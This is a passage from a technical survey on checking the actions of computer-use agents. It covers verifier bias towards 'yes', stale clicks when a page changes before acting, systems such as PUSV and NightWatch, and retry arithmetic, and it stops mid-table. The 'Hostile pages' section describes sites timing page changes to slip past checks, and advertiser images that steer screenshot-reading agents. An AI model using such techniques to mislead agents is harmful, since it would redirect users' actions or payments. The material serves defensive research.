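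Their verifier also first writes success criteria from the task alone. For each criterion, it picks the most relevant screenshots from the whole run, so it doesn't overlook early mistakes or have to read everything at once. It scores the run once without the screenshots and once with them, to expose claims that the screenshots don't support. But it uses GPT-5.2, a newer model than the two earlier verifiers used, which may account for some of the improvement.

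Rosset and colleagues warn that models writing criteria often add requirements the user never stated. Self-grounded verification has the same weakness, as the Ohio and Pennsylvania case shows. *VeriCUA* (2026) handles missing evidence differently, by having a second agent search for a screenshot relevant to each criterion. The judge uses the original run's latest screenshots only if the second agent finds none.

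### Approving the agent and saying "yes"

A verifier that says "yes" too often may be biased towards approving the agent or towards the word "yes" itself. The two are hard to tell apart because "yes" means approval in most checks. But Lù and colleagues also asked their judges a question where "yes" is a criticism: whether the agent had taken unnecessary actions that could cause side effects. GPT-4o, reading the page as text, flagged about 12 runs for every one in which the experts saw a risk of side effects. Either it was biased towards "yes" whatever the question, or it interpreted "could cause" far more broadly than the experts did.

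Research on simpler questions suggests that models differ in whether they favour "yes" or "no". *VaPR* (2025) reports that several open-weight vision-language models favoured "yes" in a test that pairs similar images and questions, even when the right answer was "no". After further training on pairs of better and worse answers, the models answered "no" more often than "yes". *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that rephrasing a question as yes/no significantly changes text-only models' answers, and that in English the models leaned towards "no". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found strong leans in current models too, some towards "yes" and others towards "no".

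A designer therefore has to test the particular model. One easy way is to ask each question in two opposite forms, such as "Does the passenger field show 2 adults?" and "Does the passenger field show a number of adults other than 2?" A model that answers yes to both is responding to the form of the question rather than to the screenshot.

### Wording, answer options and screenshots

Andrade and colleagues tried 28 ways of asking for the verdict, including numerical scores, true/false statements and lists of options in different orders. The verdicts were skewed towards success in all of them, but the number of options made a difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 64% of the failed web runs when it could answer only "success" or "failure". Adding "partial success" reduced this to 53% without causing more false alarms. Finer scales did not help further.

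This is a problem for a strict yes/no check, because the model must answer "yes" or "no" for a half-right result and tends to answer "yes". An agent could allow "partly" as a third answer and treat it as a "no".

An "unclear" option is of limited use because models chose it for only 1% or 2% of runs, even though some runs were ambiguous. *OS-Themis* (2026) lets its verifier answer "uncertain" but tells it to prefer "failure" if the new screenshot shows an error or a clearly unchanged page, and to use "uncertain" for other contradictions.

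Some designers instead make "no" the default. The prompt in *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) allows "true" only if the agent has clearly reached the milestone, and requires "false" if the screenshots don't support that. *EchoPath* adds a rule for typed text that the verifier must not pass a step merely because the requested words are visible. This is sensible because a field that reads "LondonLondon" also contains "London". The verifier must also check for extra characters, leftover text and signs that the work is unsaved.

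These prompts are examples of current practice, but we can't tell from their wording alone how well they work. Andrade and colleagues' ordinary verifier was already instructed not to assume the agent was right, and it still accepted about half of the failures. A rule that names a specific mistake to look for seems more promising than a general instruction to be strict.

*EchoPath* also makes the verifier write its assessment before its verdict. Judging by the drop from 56% to 53% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, this won't prevent many errors, but it gives the agent or the user a written explanation to examine.

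All three systems give the verifier screenshots from before and after the action. Some questions require both, such as whether the number of items in the cart went up by one. The later screenshot is enough to answer "Does the passenger field show 2 adults?", and an earlier one showing a different number might confuse the model. Qian's good results with pairs of screenshots don't show whether the earlier screenshot helps, because the controlled comparison was with a critic that had no screenshots.

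### From whole runs to single actions

The false acceptance rates from Andrade, Lù, Rosset and their colleagues are all for whole runs. They don't give the error rate of a check on one click, which tests only a single condition written down beforehand.

That written condition serves much the same purpose as the description in self-grounded verification, as long as its author hasn't seen the result. It also has to be specific. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 47% of failures when Andrade and colleagues gave it general, human-written guidance for judging each type of web task, but 29% when it wrote its own description of the particular task.

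Other results suggest that some of the bias will remain in single-action checks. Verifiers did worst on the shortest runs. On average, three models accepted 60% of failed web runs that lasted up to five steps, and 35% of those with more than 20. This trend doesn't necessarily extend to a single action, because long failed runs have often gone obviously wrong, while in short ones the agent has usually stopped early with a plausible result. But a single wrong click can also lead to a page that looks plausible.

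Perception errors should carry over more directly. Even with self-grounded verification, the model miscounted objects in pictures and missed that an agent had posted a comment in the wrong place. To catch the misplaced comment, it had to notice which small button the agent clicked. The two plus buttons on a flight form pose the same difficulty.

If the true false acceptance rate of a team's checks is about 20%, the team needs around 60 failed actions to estimate it to within ten percentage points. When nine in ten actions succeed, the team has to label about 600 actions to find that many failures.

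## Checking that the page has not changed before the click

A verifier can read a screenshot correctly and still approve a click that goes wrong, because the page may change before the click happens. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) measured the time between screenshot and action for Claude Opus 4.6 on ten tasks from the OSWorld desktop benchmark. The average was 6.51 seconds, and the times ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds.

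Most of the gap is the model's processing time, so it can be longer for web agents that read long pages. In *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents* (2026), the model took 47.30 seconds per step to process the full HTML of office websites and 11.68 seconds to process a shortened version.

*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Forbes homepage. The agent looks at the page and decides where to click to continue reading. While it is thinking, an advertisement loads over part of that area. The click lands on the advertisement, and the browser goes to the advertiser's page. A person would probably have noticed the advertisement and closed it.

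Stale actions like this one may be fairly common. In *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, Su, Shao and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 17% of the steps in their OSWorld runs were stale. They based the estimate on changes to the screen, so it doesn't show how many clicks did harm.

### The same click on a different target

Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, or TOCTOU. In the classic example, a program checks that a user may open the file with a certain name, then opens it. If something makes the name refer to another file in between, the program opens a file it never checked. One remedy is to keep a direct reference to the file instead of looking it up by name again. Another is to check and open the file in a single operation, which leaves no time for a change.

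Jiang and colleagues define the same problem for web pages. Let s_c be the state of the page when the agent observes it (the time of check) and s_u its state when the action arrives (the time of use). Bind(a, s) is the element or value that action a refers to when the page is in state s. The agent has a TOCTOU problem if:

s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

In the Forbes example, the action a is a click at a fixed point on the screen. The article is at that point when the agent looks, but the advertisement is there by the time it clicks. If the advertisement had appeared in a corner instead, the page would still have changed, but the click would have hit the right target. The check therefore needs to detect a change in the target, which is much harder than detecting a change in the page.

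An expired login code doesn't quite fit this definition. The agent types the same code into the same field, but the site no longer accepts it. Su and colleagues use a broader definition that covers this case. They call an action stale if it was valid on the screen from which the agent chose it but a later change to the screen made it invalid.

### Ten agents on pages that change

To test how agents cope, Jiang and colleagues built DynWeb, a benchmark with nine practice tasks on pages that change on a fixed schedule while the agent is thinking. It also includes five tasks on real websites, such as opening a particular promotion on eBay's homepage before the next one replaces it. Each task has a rule that decides whether the change caught the agent out. They tried ten open-source agents:

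| What changes | Example | Tasks | Agents caught out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The interface | A subscription pop-up covers the button that opens an article | 5 | 7 of 10 |
| The data | A plane ticket rises from $500 to $700 when the user's limit is $600 | 7 | 10 of 10 |
| Whether a step is still valid | A one-time login code expires | 2 | 10 of 10 |

Seven agents failed all 14 tasks. The other three, Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use, passed all five interface tasks and failed the remaining nine.

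These three agents tell the browser which element to click, so the browser can look up the element's current position. If a late banner has pushed a button down the page, the click follows the button. If the button has gone, the action usually fails with an error instead of clicking something else. The seven other agents click at coordinates. One of them, Midscene, also reads the structure of the page, but this didn't help because it still clicks at a fixed point.

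An agent can click the right element and still make a mistake if the data on the page changes before the click. In the ticket task, the agent sees a price of $500 and correctly decides to buy. By the time it presses the button, the price has risen to $700, and the next page doesn't show the new price.

The researchers designed the practice pages to change at a bad moment, so these results show that the agents had no protection against such changes, but not how often ordinary pages cause these failures. Some of the real tasks are also nearly impossible for a slow agent. Two ask for the current price of Apple shares or Bitcoin, which changes every few seconds, and an out-of-date answer counts as a failure.

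### Watching the page while the model thinks

Jiang and colleagues' remedy is to record changes to the page during the gap. When the agent takes its observation, their program starts two monitors that are built into modern browsers:

- MutationObserver reports changes to the DOM. The program asks it for added or removed elements, changed text, and changes to attributes that affect what an element does or means, such as whether it is disabled, hidden or linked to another address. It ignores purely cosmetic changes such as a new background colour.
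- ResizeObserver reports when a visible element changes size, which can happen without any change to the DOM.

Just before the action, the program checks the record. If the record is empty, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the program cancels the action and tells the user that the page has changed.

They added this check to a sample agent published by OpenAI and ran each of the 14 tasks ten times, counting a task as a failure if a page change misled the agent even once. The agent failed every task without the check and none with it. Warning the agent in its instructions about page updates made no difference, because the agent still didn't get a new view of the page before it acted.

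The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step, but it can't remove the gap completely, because checking the record and clicking are separate commands and the browser reports changes with a slight delay. The remaining gap was about 0.13 seconds. If the agent thinks for ten seconds, the check makes the gap about 77 times shorter.

The 100% success rate means only that the agent never acted on an outdated page, so a program that cancelled every action would get the same score. Jiang and colleagues don't report how many tasks the agent completed with the check, or how often the check raised a false alarm. They acknowledge that harmless updates, such as a new advertisement, can cause unnecessary stops. The Apple share price changes every few seconds, so an agent that thinks for ten seconds could be stopped every time it tried to report the price.

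Closing the last 0.13-second gap would require help from browser makers. Jiang and colleagues suggest two features that browsers currently lack. The first would let an agent submit an action along with a precondition, such as the identity or position of its target. The browser would carry out the action only if the condition still held, and otherwise return an error so that the agent could look again. The second would let the agent briefly freeze the part of the page it is about to click.

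### Comparing two screenshots

An agent that works from screenshots can do a similar check without access to the DOM. Xu's system, pre-execution UI state verification (PUSV), takes a new screenshot just before each click and compares it with the one the model used. It runs three tests and cancels the click if any of them detects a change:

| Test | When it cancels the click | What it catches | What it misses |
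|---|---|---|---|
| Around the target | A square of 160 by 160 pixels around the click scores below 0.92 for similarity, where 1 means identical | Something new on top of the target | Pop-ups elsewhere on the screen |
| Rest of the screen | More than 0.2% of the pixels change in brightness by more than 20 levels out of 255 | Banners and dialogs away from the target | Changes confined to the square around the target |
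| Open windows | A new window has a word such as "alert" or "warning" in its title | Some warning dialogs | Windows that were already on the list, and anything inside a web page |

Xu tested PUSV against a hostile program that ran on the same computer and changed the screen during the gap. PUSV cancelled the click in all 180 trials in which the change was visible. No single test caught every change. For example, only the test of the whole screen caught a small banner in the corner, and only the test around the target caught a window that appeared directly over the button.

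PUSV cancelled only one of 45 clicks when the hostile change was inside the web page and left no visible trace, and an unrelated animation in the browser caused that cancellation. Neither a screenshot comparison nor a yes/no question about the screenshots can detect such a change, because the two images look the same.

The check raised no false alarms in 30 trials without interference, but this is a small sample. A check that raises false alarms in 5% of such trials would still raise none in 30 about a fifth of the time. The trials also took place on a desktop where little moved apart from the cursor and the clock.

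The test around the target also had a narrower margin than it first appears. Xu chose the threshold of 0.92 after harmless changes scored at least 0.97 and two kinds of hostile change scored 0.63 and 0.54. In later trials, some hostile changes scored as high as 0.89, so a slightly less conspicuous change might have passed.

### Changes that don't matter

The whole-screen test is very sensitive on a web page. On a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel screen, 0.2% is an area of about 64 by 64 pixels, much smaller than a typical advertisement. If an advertisement changes every 30 seconds and the agent takes 6.5 seconds to act, the advertisement will change during about 22% of those waits, and those clicks could be cancelled unnecessarily.

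Su and colleagues tested PUSV on 49 web tasks with changing content, such as live dashboards, carousels and games. They left out the test of open windows, which doesn't apply inside a web page. PUSV made both of the agents they tried less successful:

| | Without PUSV | With PUSV |
|---|---|---|
| Changing web pages, larger model | 39.5% | 33.3% |
| Changing web pages, smaller model | 34.7% | 32.0% |
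| OSWorld desktop tasks, larger model | 66.3% | 67.3% |
| OSWorld desktop tasks, smaller model | 56.3% | 58.7% |

Su and colleagues attribute the losses on the web to harmless refreshes, which the comparison can't distinguish from changes that affect the click. The difference for the smaller model could easily be chance, since success rates varied by several points from run to run, and they also developed a competing system. Their explanation is still plausible, because the agent has to choose an action again after a cancelled click, and a dashboard that refreshes every few seconds will probably have changed again by the time it finishes.

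A yes/no question can be worded so that irrelevant changes to the page don't affect the answer. On the flight form, the agent could mark the point it is about to click and ask, "Is the plus button in the Adults row still at the marked point, with nothing covering it?" The verifier can answer yes even if an advertisement at the side of the page has changed.

Xu estimates that asking a large language model to check the page again would add about five seconds to every action, compared with less than 0.1 seconds for PUSV. The page could also change during those five seconds, which undermines the check. The check therefore needs a much faster verifier, such as the small model in Su and colleagues' NightWatch, which takes about a quarter of a second to decide whether to discard a click as stale.

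The question must also cover everything the decision depended on. The correct answer to "Is the Buy button still there?" is yes even if the ticket price has risen to $700, so before a purchase the agent should also ask whether the price is still within the user's limit. Jiang and colleagues' monitor would have stopped that purchase because it records any change to the text. A verifier can also answer wrongly, whereas code that compares two numbers or two images is at least consistent.

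Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Computer Use*, offer a compromise that needs no vision-language model. Just before their system for desktop agents operates a control through the accessibility tree, it checks that the control is still the same one and can still perform the action. If the control has gone or been replaced, the system doesn't act and prompts the agent to look again, rather than switching to another control with a similar name. An advertisement elsewhere on the page wouldn't cause a false alarm, but the check would also miss a new price next to an unchanged Buy button, and the purchase would go ahead.

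For clicks at coordinates, the same system checks only whether the arrangement of windows has changed. This check would catch a dialog from another program but not the Forbes advertisement, which appears inside a browser window that hasn't moved. Wang and colleagues tested their system as a whole and didn't measure how much these checks contributed.

A simple way to combine the two approaches is to run the comparison first and ask the question only if something has changed. The agent then loses no time on a still page, and a rotating advertisement triggers one question instead of cancelling the click. This wouldn't help with invisible changes, because the comparison wouldn't detect them and the agent would never ask the question.

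### Correcting a click instead of choosing again

Once a check has found a stale action, the obvious response is to show the model the new page and let it decide again. But this takes several more seconds, during which the page can change again. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, compared this with carrying out the original action and with a quick correction that changed only the position of the click or the text to be typed. They ran 100 trials of each with the model Qwen3.8-27B:

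| What changed while the model was thinking | Original action | New decision | Quick correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A balloon moved slowly (2 pixels per second) | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| A balloon moved faster (4 pixels per second) | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| A balloon jumped once and then stayed still | 0% | 99% | 100% |
| A new login code replaced the old one | 0% | 98% | 100% |
| A banner pushed a button to a new position | 0% | Not reported | 100% |

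With the slow balloon, a false alarm caused a failure. The original click was slightly off but would still have hit the balloon. The program detected the movement and asked the model again, but the balloon had moved out of reach by the time the new click arrived. Asking again worked well only when the page changed once and then stayed still, as it does when a banner loads.

The quick correction took about a thousandth of a second, while a new decision added as much as 6.1 seconds. But Chen and Wang had to write a separate correction for each task, such as finding the balloon in the latest image. An agent that names the element it wants to click gets some of this benefit automatically, because the browser finds the element's new position.

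Correcting the click's position also can't help when the agent should now do something else. In another of their tasks, a trading signal reversed after two seconds. The model chose correctly every time when the page was paused until it acted, and failed every time when the page kept running, because its decision was out of date. The ticket that rises to $700 is similar, since the agent has to give up the purchase.

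### Hostile pages

A website's owner controls what its pages show and when they change, so a hostile site could exploit the gap deliberately. Jiang and colleagues tested their check against this by trying to time page changes to fall within the remaining 0.13 seconds. They succeeded in 2 of 1,000 trials with one timing method and 3 of 1,000 with another.

This is better than a simple calculation would suggest. If the agent's thinking time is equally likely to be anything between 10 and 15 seconds, one well-timed change falls within the window with a probability of at most:

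0.13 / (15 − 10) = 2.6%

Real thinking times don't follow such a neat pattern, and the window isn't always the same length. A rate of 0.2% or 0.3% may be acceptable when the worst outcome is a visit to an advertiser's page. It is harder to accept for payments, especially if a site can try many times.

Checking for changes also doesn't protect against a page that was misleading from the start. A hostile page can mislead a verifier that reads the same page as the agent. *MIRAGE* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that images supplied by advertisers or merchants can influence the actions of agents that read screenshots, even on a trusted website. The experiments were on agents, not verifiers, but a vision-language model that checks the same screenshot may well have the same weakness.

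Code that compares two versions of a page is harder to mislead in this way because it doesn't interpret what the page shows, but each of the two systems misses some changes. Jiang and colleagues' monitor can detect changes in a page's DOM that leave no visible trace, but not a window from another program. PUSV can detect the window but missed nearly all the invisible changes. Xu recommends adding a DOM check to PUSV but hasn't tested one.

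## NightWatch and a small model that answers fixed questions continuously

NightWatch, which Su and colleagues presented in November 2026, monitors the screen the whole time the agent is thinking, acting or waiting, rather than checking it once just before a click. Its verifier, NightWatch-0.8B, is a vision-language model with 0.8 billion parameters that answers questions from a fixed bank of 16. The system uses simple rules that compare the answers with thresholds to determine whether to interrupt the agent, cancel its action or give it a new screenshot. NightWatch does not change the agent's model or its set of actions.

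NightWatch-0.8B is a "System 1" model, a term borrowed from the psychology of fast, intuitive judgment. Models of this kind write no text and instead return a probability for each permitted answer. Zhang (2026), in *Where the Image Sits*, describes one way to do this. The model reads the prompt once, and a program looks only at how likely each permitted answer would be as the next word:

p(yes) = P("yes") / (P("yes") + P("no"))

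If the model would continue with "yes" 60% of the time and with "no" 20% of the time, p(yes) is 0.75.

### Sixteen questions for any screen

Ordinary code does most of the monitoring by comparing ten frames a second. It ignores changes as small as a blinking cursor and treats a change as significant if it covers at least 0.04% of the frame. The model answers questions whenever there is a significant change, and also just before each action and again afterwards.

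| Group | What the questions ask |
|---|---|
| Change and stability (3) | Is the screen still moving? Is something loading? What kind of change just happened? |
| Events (5) | Is there a new dialog, error message, brief notification or page? Has the active window lost its place? |
| Target of the next action (4) | Is it still there? Does something cover it? Has it changed? Does it look disabled? |
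| Effect and readiness (4) | Did the action have a visible effect? Was the result unexpected? Has the screen settled? Is a long operation running? |

All but one of the fixed questions are yes/no questions. The exception, about the kind of change, has eight possible answers, including a dialog, an ordinary page update, an advert and the clock. None of the questions is about a particular task, so nobody has to write new ones for a new website.

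### Interrupting, voiding and waking

NightWatch interrupts the agent's reasoning if the probability of a new dialog, an error or a different page reaches 50%. It lets the agent continue if the change is at least 60% likely to be harmless, such as an advert or a moving cursor. After an interruption, the agent restarts the step with the current screenshot and without its unfinished reasoning. In one test, the agent had to acknowledge alarms on a server dashboard, and another server turned red about a second after it started thinking about the first. The interruption let the agent deal with the new alarm immediately.

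After the agent chooses an action, NightWatch can void it, cancelling it before it reaches the page. It does this if the probability is at least 0.8 that the target has gone or changed, that something now covers it, or that a new dialog has appeared.

After an action, NightWatch waits for the page to settle and then wakes the agent with a new screenshot. It usually does this once 0.3 seconds have passed without a significant change, the probability that the screen has settled is at least 0.99, and the probability that something is loading is low. The agent never waits longer than ten seconds. NightWatch also allows at most two interruptions and two voided actions per step, so a page that keeps changing can't delay the agent forever.

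Two questions in the last group resemble postcondition checks: whether the action had a visible effect and whether the result was unexpected. But NightWatch doesn't pass these answers to the agent. A wake only determines when the agent gets its next screenshot, so the agent still has to judge whether the action worked.

### One request before a click

In a colour-matching game, the agent had to click the swatch that matched a target colour while the swatches changed places. It chose the cyan one and took 5.8 seconds to produce the click. NightWatch then sent its model the task, the action "click at (640, 378)" and four images:

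1. The screenshot from which the agent had chosen the click.
2. The current screen, with a red circle at the point of the click.
3. A close-up of that point from the first screenshot.
4. A close-up of the same area now.

The request also contained five yes/no fields:

| Field | Question in short | Answer that counts against the click |
|---|---|---|
| dialog | Has a dialog or pop-up appeared since image 1? | Yes |
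| target_present | Is the element from image 3 still in its place in image 4? | No |
| target_occluded | Does anything that was absent from image 1 now cover the circled point? | Yes |
| target_changed | Has the area changed in a way that matters for the click? | Yes |
| target_disabled | Does the element in the middle of image 4 look greyed out or unready? | Yes |

The model answered no to target_present with a probability of 0.97. This was above the 0.8 threshold, so NightWatch voided the click, which would have hit an orange swatch. The agent looked again and solved the task with its next click.

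Any one of the first four fields can block a click. The rule doesn't include target_disabled, so a greyed-out button would not stop the action. The full wording of target_occluded also instructs the model not to flag a click inside a dialog the agent had already seen, which could otherwise easily cause a false alarm.

In the web tests, the agent receives an error message naming the field that voided its click, while in the desktop tasks it gets only a new screenshot.

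### Training labels from a teacher and from the future

To train the model, Su and colleagues had a language model write 360 practice tasks for the kinds of applications in OSWorld. They discarded any instruction that closely resembled a test task. An agent's attempts at the practice tasks produced about 14,700 moments at which the model had to answer questions.

Most of the labels came from Jev, a commercial System 1 model that TypeSafe AI released in September 2026. Jev received the same requests as the small model. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), Jev processes its input once and uses the result for every question, which is how such models can answer several questions in one quick call.

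The recorded frames settled some questions without a teacher. If nothing on the screen changed while the agent was reasoning, for example, no new dialog can have appeared. When such a fact agreed with Jev's answer, the label combined them:

Label = 0.3 × fact + 0.7 × Jev's probability

If the right answer was yes and Jev gave yes a probability of 0.8, the label was 0.86. When Jev's answer differed from the right answer on something that could be determined from the pixels, the right answer replaced Jev's.

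Whether a screen has settled is harder to label, because a page that has finished loading can look the same as one that has only paused. Su and colleagues labelled each moment in hindsight, counting it as settled if the recording showed no significant change during the following second. If they had instead labelled a screen as settled only after it had been still for a while, a model trained on those labels could never have woken the agent sooner than a simple timer.

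They also added 15,000 examples from artificial web pages, where the right answers were known exactly, to cover rare events such as error messages.

### How far to trust the probabilities

Su and colleagues report accuracy for only one of the 16 questions, whether the screen has settled. Given one settled and one unsettled screen, the model assigns the settled one a higher probability 91.7% of the time. They also tested the 0.99 threshold 0.3 seconds after actions that had not yet changed the screen. The model correctly woke the agent on 183 of 196 screens that had reached their final state, and woke it too early on 1 of 201 that had not.

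This false acceptance rate is very low, but it applies to only one situation, and the researchers evaluated the threshold on these same examples. The missing figures matter more for voiding, because without them we can't tell how often target_present causes a false alarm or accepts a target that has changed.

A threshold of 0.5 or 0.8 is also only as reliable as the probabilities it is applied to. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, NightWatch's teacher, on 37 sets of text questions. Jev ranked prompt injections (hidden instructions meant to hijack a language model) above harmless texts almost perfectly, but at a threshold of 0.5 it caught only half of them. On a test about unfair contract terms, choosing a separate threshold for each question raised Jev's score from 0.50 to 0.75.

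*Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (2026) reports a more favourable result. On items with known probabilities, Jev's yes/no answers had an average overlap of 0.918 with the correct values, where 1 would be a perfect match. But probabilities that are close on average can still fall on the wrong side of a threshold in a particular task, and NightWatch uses the same threshold for dialogs, errors and page changes on every site.

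Zhang found that putting the image at the end of the prompt changed 41.0% of the decisions of Jev-style models and lowered their accuracy by 18.6 percentage points. NightWatch avoids this arrangement by listing its images before the questions, but the order is worth testing in similar verifiers.

### Deciding when the page is ready

Even an accurate verifier raises a false alarm if it looks too early, as when the passenger counter hasn't redrawn yet.

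The usual solution is a fixed wait, but no single length suits every page. In Su and colleagues' desktop runs, the screen took a median of 1.22 seconds to settle, while one action in a hundred took more than 15.8 seconds. If T is the time a page needs, t is the fixed wait and c is the cost of looking too early, the average waste per step is:

Waste = average of max(t − T, 0) + c × P(T > t)

A longer wait increases the first term and reduces the second. NightWatch avoids most of this trade-off, but it has its own delay of at least 0.65 seconds. It takes about 0.05 seconds on average to receive the next frame, 0.3 seconds to confirm that the screen is still and another 0.3 seconds for the model to answer. If every page took the same time to settle, a fixed wait would be better.

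Ikeura, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WaitLens*, studied the same decision at Meituan, a Chinese delivery and booking company whose testing agents waited 20 seconds after every action. People reviewed 468 clicks and found that 62.9% of the waiting time came after the page was ready. Two general vision-language models, a small one and the much larger Qwen3.8-Max, each classified about 75% of unready screens as ready, another case of a verifier answering yes too often. Training the small model on recordings of loading screens reduced its rate to 24.6%.

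The trained model, WaitLens, shortened the average wait from 20 seconds to 2.2, but it returned 15.6% of screenshots too early. A fixed wait of three seconds would have returned 13.2% too early on the same recordings, so the model saved less than a second per action compared with a well-chosen timer. The timer would be harder to choose for a new network or device, though.

Some of the premature screenshots showed a shop's name and layout before its list of offers had loaded. Others looked complete, but a price changed afterwards. NightWatch could make the same mistake, because its training labels count a page as settled if nothing moves for one second, even if the search results arrive two seconds later. Ikeura and colleagues suggest giving the model the agent's last action and its goal. NightWatch's requests already include both, but its question about whether the page has settled doesn't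 refer to them.

### The gain on OSWorld is time

Su and colleagues ran 100 tasks from OSWorld-Verified three times each, with a large and a small agent:

| Average per task | Large agent alone | Large agent with NightWatch | Small agent alone | Small agent with NightWatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 66.3% | 68.0% | 56.3% | 58.7% |
| Time outside the agent's reasoning | 197 s | 133 s | 190 s | 112 s |
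| Share of time wasted | 16.3% | 7.7% | 16.2% | 5.4% |
| Total time | 666 s | 615 s | 702 s | 625 s |

For the large agent, NightWatch reduced the time outside reasoning by 33% and the share of wasted time by 53%. Wasted time includes idle waiting, discarded reasoning and actions that did nothing because the agent relied on a bad screenshot. Total task time fell by only 8%, because the agent spends most of each task reasoning and NightWatch doesn't speed that up.

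Success differed by five runs out of 300, well within the variation between repeated runs, so Su and colleagues describe it as "on par". Desktop programs mostly stay still while the agent thinks, so NightWatch voided only about three actions per 100 tasks. Most of the saving came from waking the agent sooner. A version that relied on stillness alone and never interrupted or voided spent 180 seconds per task outside reasoning, compared with 113 for NightWatch in the same test.

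### Web pages that keep changing

NightWatch should have more chances to improve success when pages change during a task. Su and colleagues tested this on 49 tasks from DynaCU-Bench, introduced in *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* (2026). The large agent succeeded in 44.2% of runs with NightWatch and 39.5% without it. The small agent succeeded in 34.7% of runs either way.

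The large agent's gain was seven runs out of 147. The share of tasks it solved at least once in three attempts didn't change, which suggests that NightWatch mainly made the agent more consistent. The scoring program also used Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge, and in Andrade and colleagues' tests that model marked about half of the failed web runs as successful.

Further tests replaced the small model or removed one intervention at a time:

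| What controlled the large agent's timing | Success rate | Time per task |
|---|---|---|
| NightWatch | 44.2% | 113 s |
| NightWatch, waking on stillness alone | 38.1% | 123 s |
| NightWatch without voiding | 36.1% | 133 s |
| NightWatch without interruptions | 30.6% | 133 s |
| Jev, the teacher, answering the questions | 36.7% | 129 s |
| D3-27B, a model over 30 times larger, answering the questions | 32.7% | 124 s |
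| Fixed wait of two seconds | 33.3% | 128 s |
| Rules based only on changed pixels | 30.6% | 132 s |

The fixed-wait result is a reason to be careful with these success rates. The fixed wait imitates the pause in the agent's ordinary loop, but it scored 33.3%, compared with 39.5% for the ordinary loop. The researchers rebuilt the wait inside NightWatch's control program, so the 6.2-point gap could come from that program or from chance. The gap is larger than NightWatch's 4.7-point lead over the ordinary loop.

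Without voiding, the area around the target had changed before 15.9% of targeted actions. With voiding, this fell to 3.6%, and NightWatch voided actions on only about 6% of steps. This evidence for voiding doesn't depend on success rates.

The comparison with D3-27B shows the value of speed, but it doesn't show that NightWatch-0.8B reads screens better. D3-27B took 7.6 seconds per call, long enough for the page to change again before it answered. NightWatch-0.8B took about a quarter of a second before each action, and Jev took 0.59 seconds. NightWatch-0.8B was also trained specifically for these questions, and D3-27B had to use the same thresholds. A fair test of accuracy would give all three models the same recorded screens and ignore response time.

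Even a fast verifier can't help much if the agent is too slow. On 21 of the 49 web tasks, the large agent failed every run with or without NightWatch. It spent an average of 9.1 seconds thinking per action, and most of these runs timed out.

Chen and Wang's controller, Chronotope, also watches the screen during reasoning, but it is designed to avoid some of the restarts that follow a voided click by quickly correcting the pending action when that is enough. It leaves out several of the model calls that other agents make. With a 27-billion-parameter model, its median response time was 85.5% shorter than that of a rival, Agent S3.

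### Generic questions and a wrong passenger count

Su and colleagues trained NightWatch's model on desktop tasks and artificial web pages, then used it on the new pages of DynaCU-Bench without changing a question or threshold. ReUseIt's checks, by comparison, come from 20 runs of each family of tasks.

But on the flight form, NightWatch would not catch a mistaken click on the plus button beside children. The button is present, enabled and uncovered, the click has a visible effect, and the page settles normally. The question about unexpected results mentions an action hitting the wrong element, but NightWatch describes the action to its model only as a click at certain coordinates, without saying which button the agent meant to press.

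A ticket price that rises from $500 to $700 could also go unnoticed, because the close-ups cover only the area around the click and an ordinary update to the same page doesn't trigger an interruption. None of the 16 questions covers leftover or extra characters in typed text either, which the verifier in *EchoPath* looks for.

Checking single steps against a stated expectation can be accurate. *AnchorGUI* (2026) describes an evaluator that judges whether the screen after an action matches the result the agent expected. In an audit of 535 steps, it wrongly accepted 3 of the 129 mismatches (2.3%) and wrongly rejected 24 of the 406 steps that had gone as expected (5.9%). With only 129 mismatches, the true false acceptance rate could be as high as about 7%, but this is still far lower than the rate for most judges of whole runs.

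The same question can also take the task into account at every step. In *Bel*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had an agent propose several actions, drew each click on its own copy of the screenshot, and asked Jev how likely each action was to be correct. Their system, Bel, replaced the agent's first choice only if that choice scored poorly and another action scored clearly better. On recorded steps from real websites, this raised one small agent's share of correct actions from 38.0% to 50.8%. The gain was smaller when Jev received the click's coordinates as text instead of a drawing on the screenshot, so the red circle in NightWatch's requests probably helps too.

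Fan and colleagues' question is broad enough to cover the wrong plus button, but Jev has to infer from the task that the user wants two adults and no children, which a written condition states directly. The agent could use NightWatch's generic questions to decide when to check, then ask once whether the field shows two adults and no children. Adding that question to NightWatch as a seventeenth field would take little extra time, but NightWatch-0.8B was trained on a fixed set of questions, and Su and colleagues did not test how well it answers new ones.

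## When a failed check should lead to a retry

After a failed check, ReUseIt's agent can repeat the step up to three times. Whether repeating helps depends on how often the agent gets the step right, how often the verifier is wrong, and whether doing the action twice causes harm.

### Three attempts with an imperfect verifier

Suppose that each attempt at a step succeeds with probability p. The verifier accepts a successful attempt with probability s and a failed one with probability f. (So f is the false acceptance rate, and 1 − s is the false alarm rate.) The agent moves on as soon as the verifier answers yes. Each attempt can end in three ways:

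- It succeeds and the verifier accepts it, with probability ps.
- It fails and the verifier accepts it anyway, with probability (1 − p)f.
- The verifier rejects it, with probability r = 1 − ps − (1 − p)f.

The agent needs a second attempt with probability r and a third with probability r². If it gives up after n attempts, the probabilities of the possible results are:

Correct = ps × (1 + r + … + rⁿ⁻¹)

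Silently wrong = (1 − p)f × (1 + r + … + rⁿ⁻¹)

Unresolved = rⁿ

If an agent succeeds 80% of the time and its verifier accepts 95% of successes and 20% of failures, then ps is 0.76, (1 − p)f is 0.04 and r is 0.2. For three attempts, the sum in brackets is 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 = 1.24.

| | Correct | Silently wrong | Unresolved |
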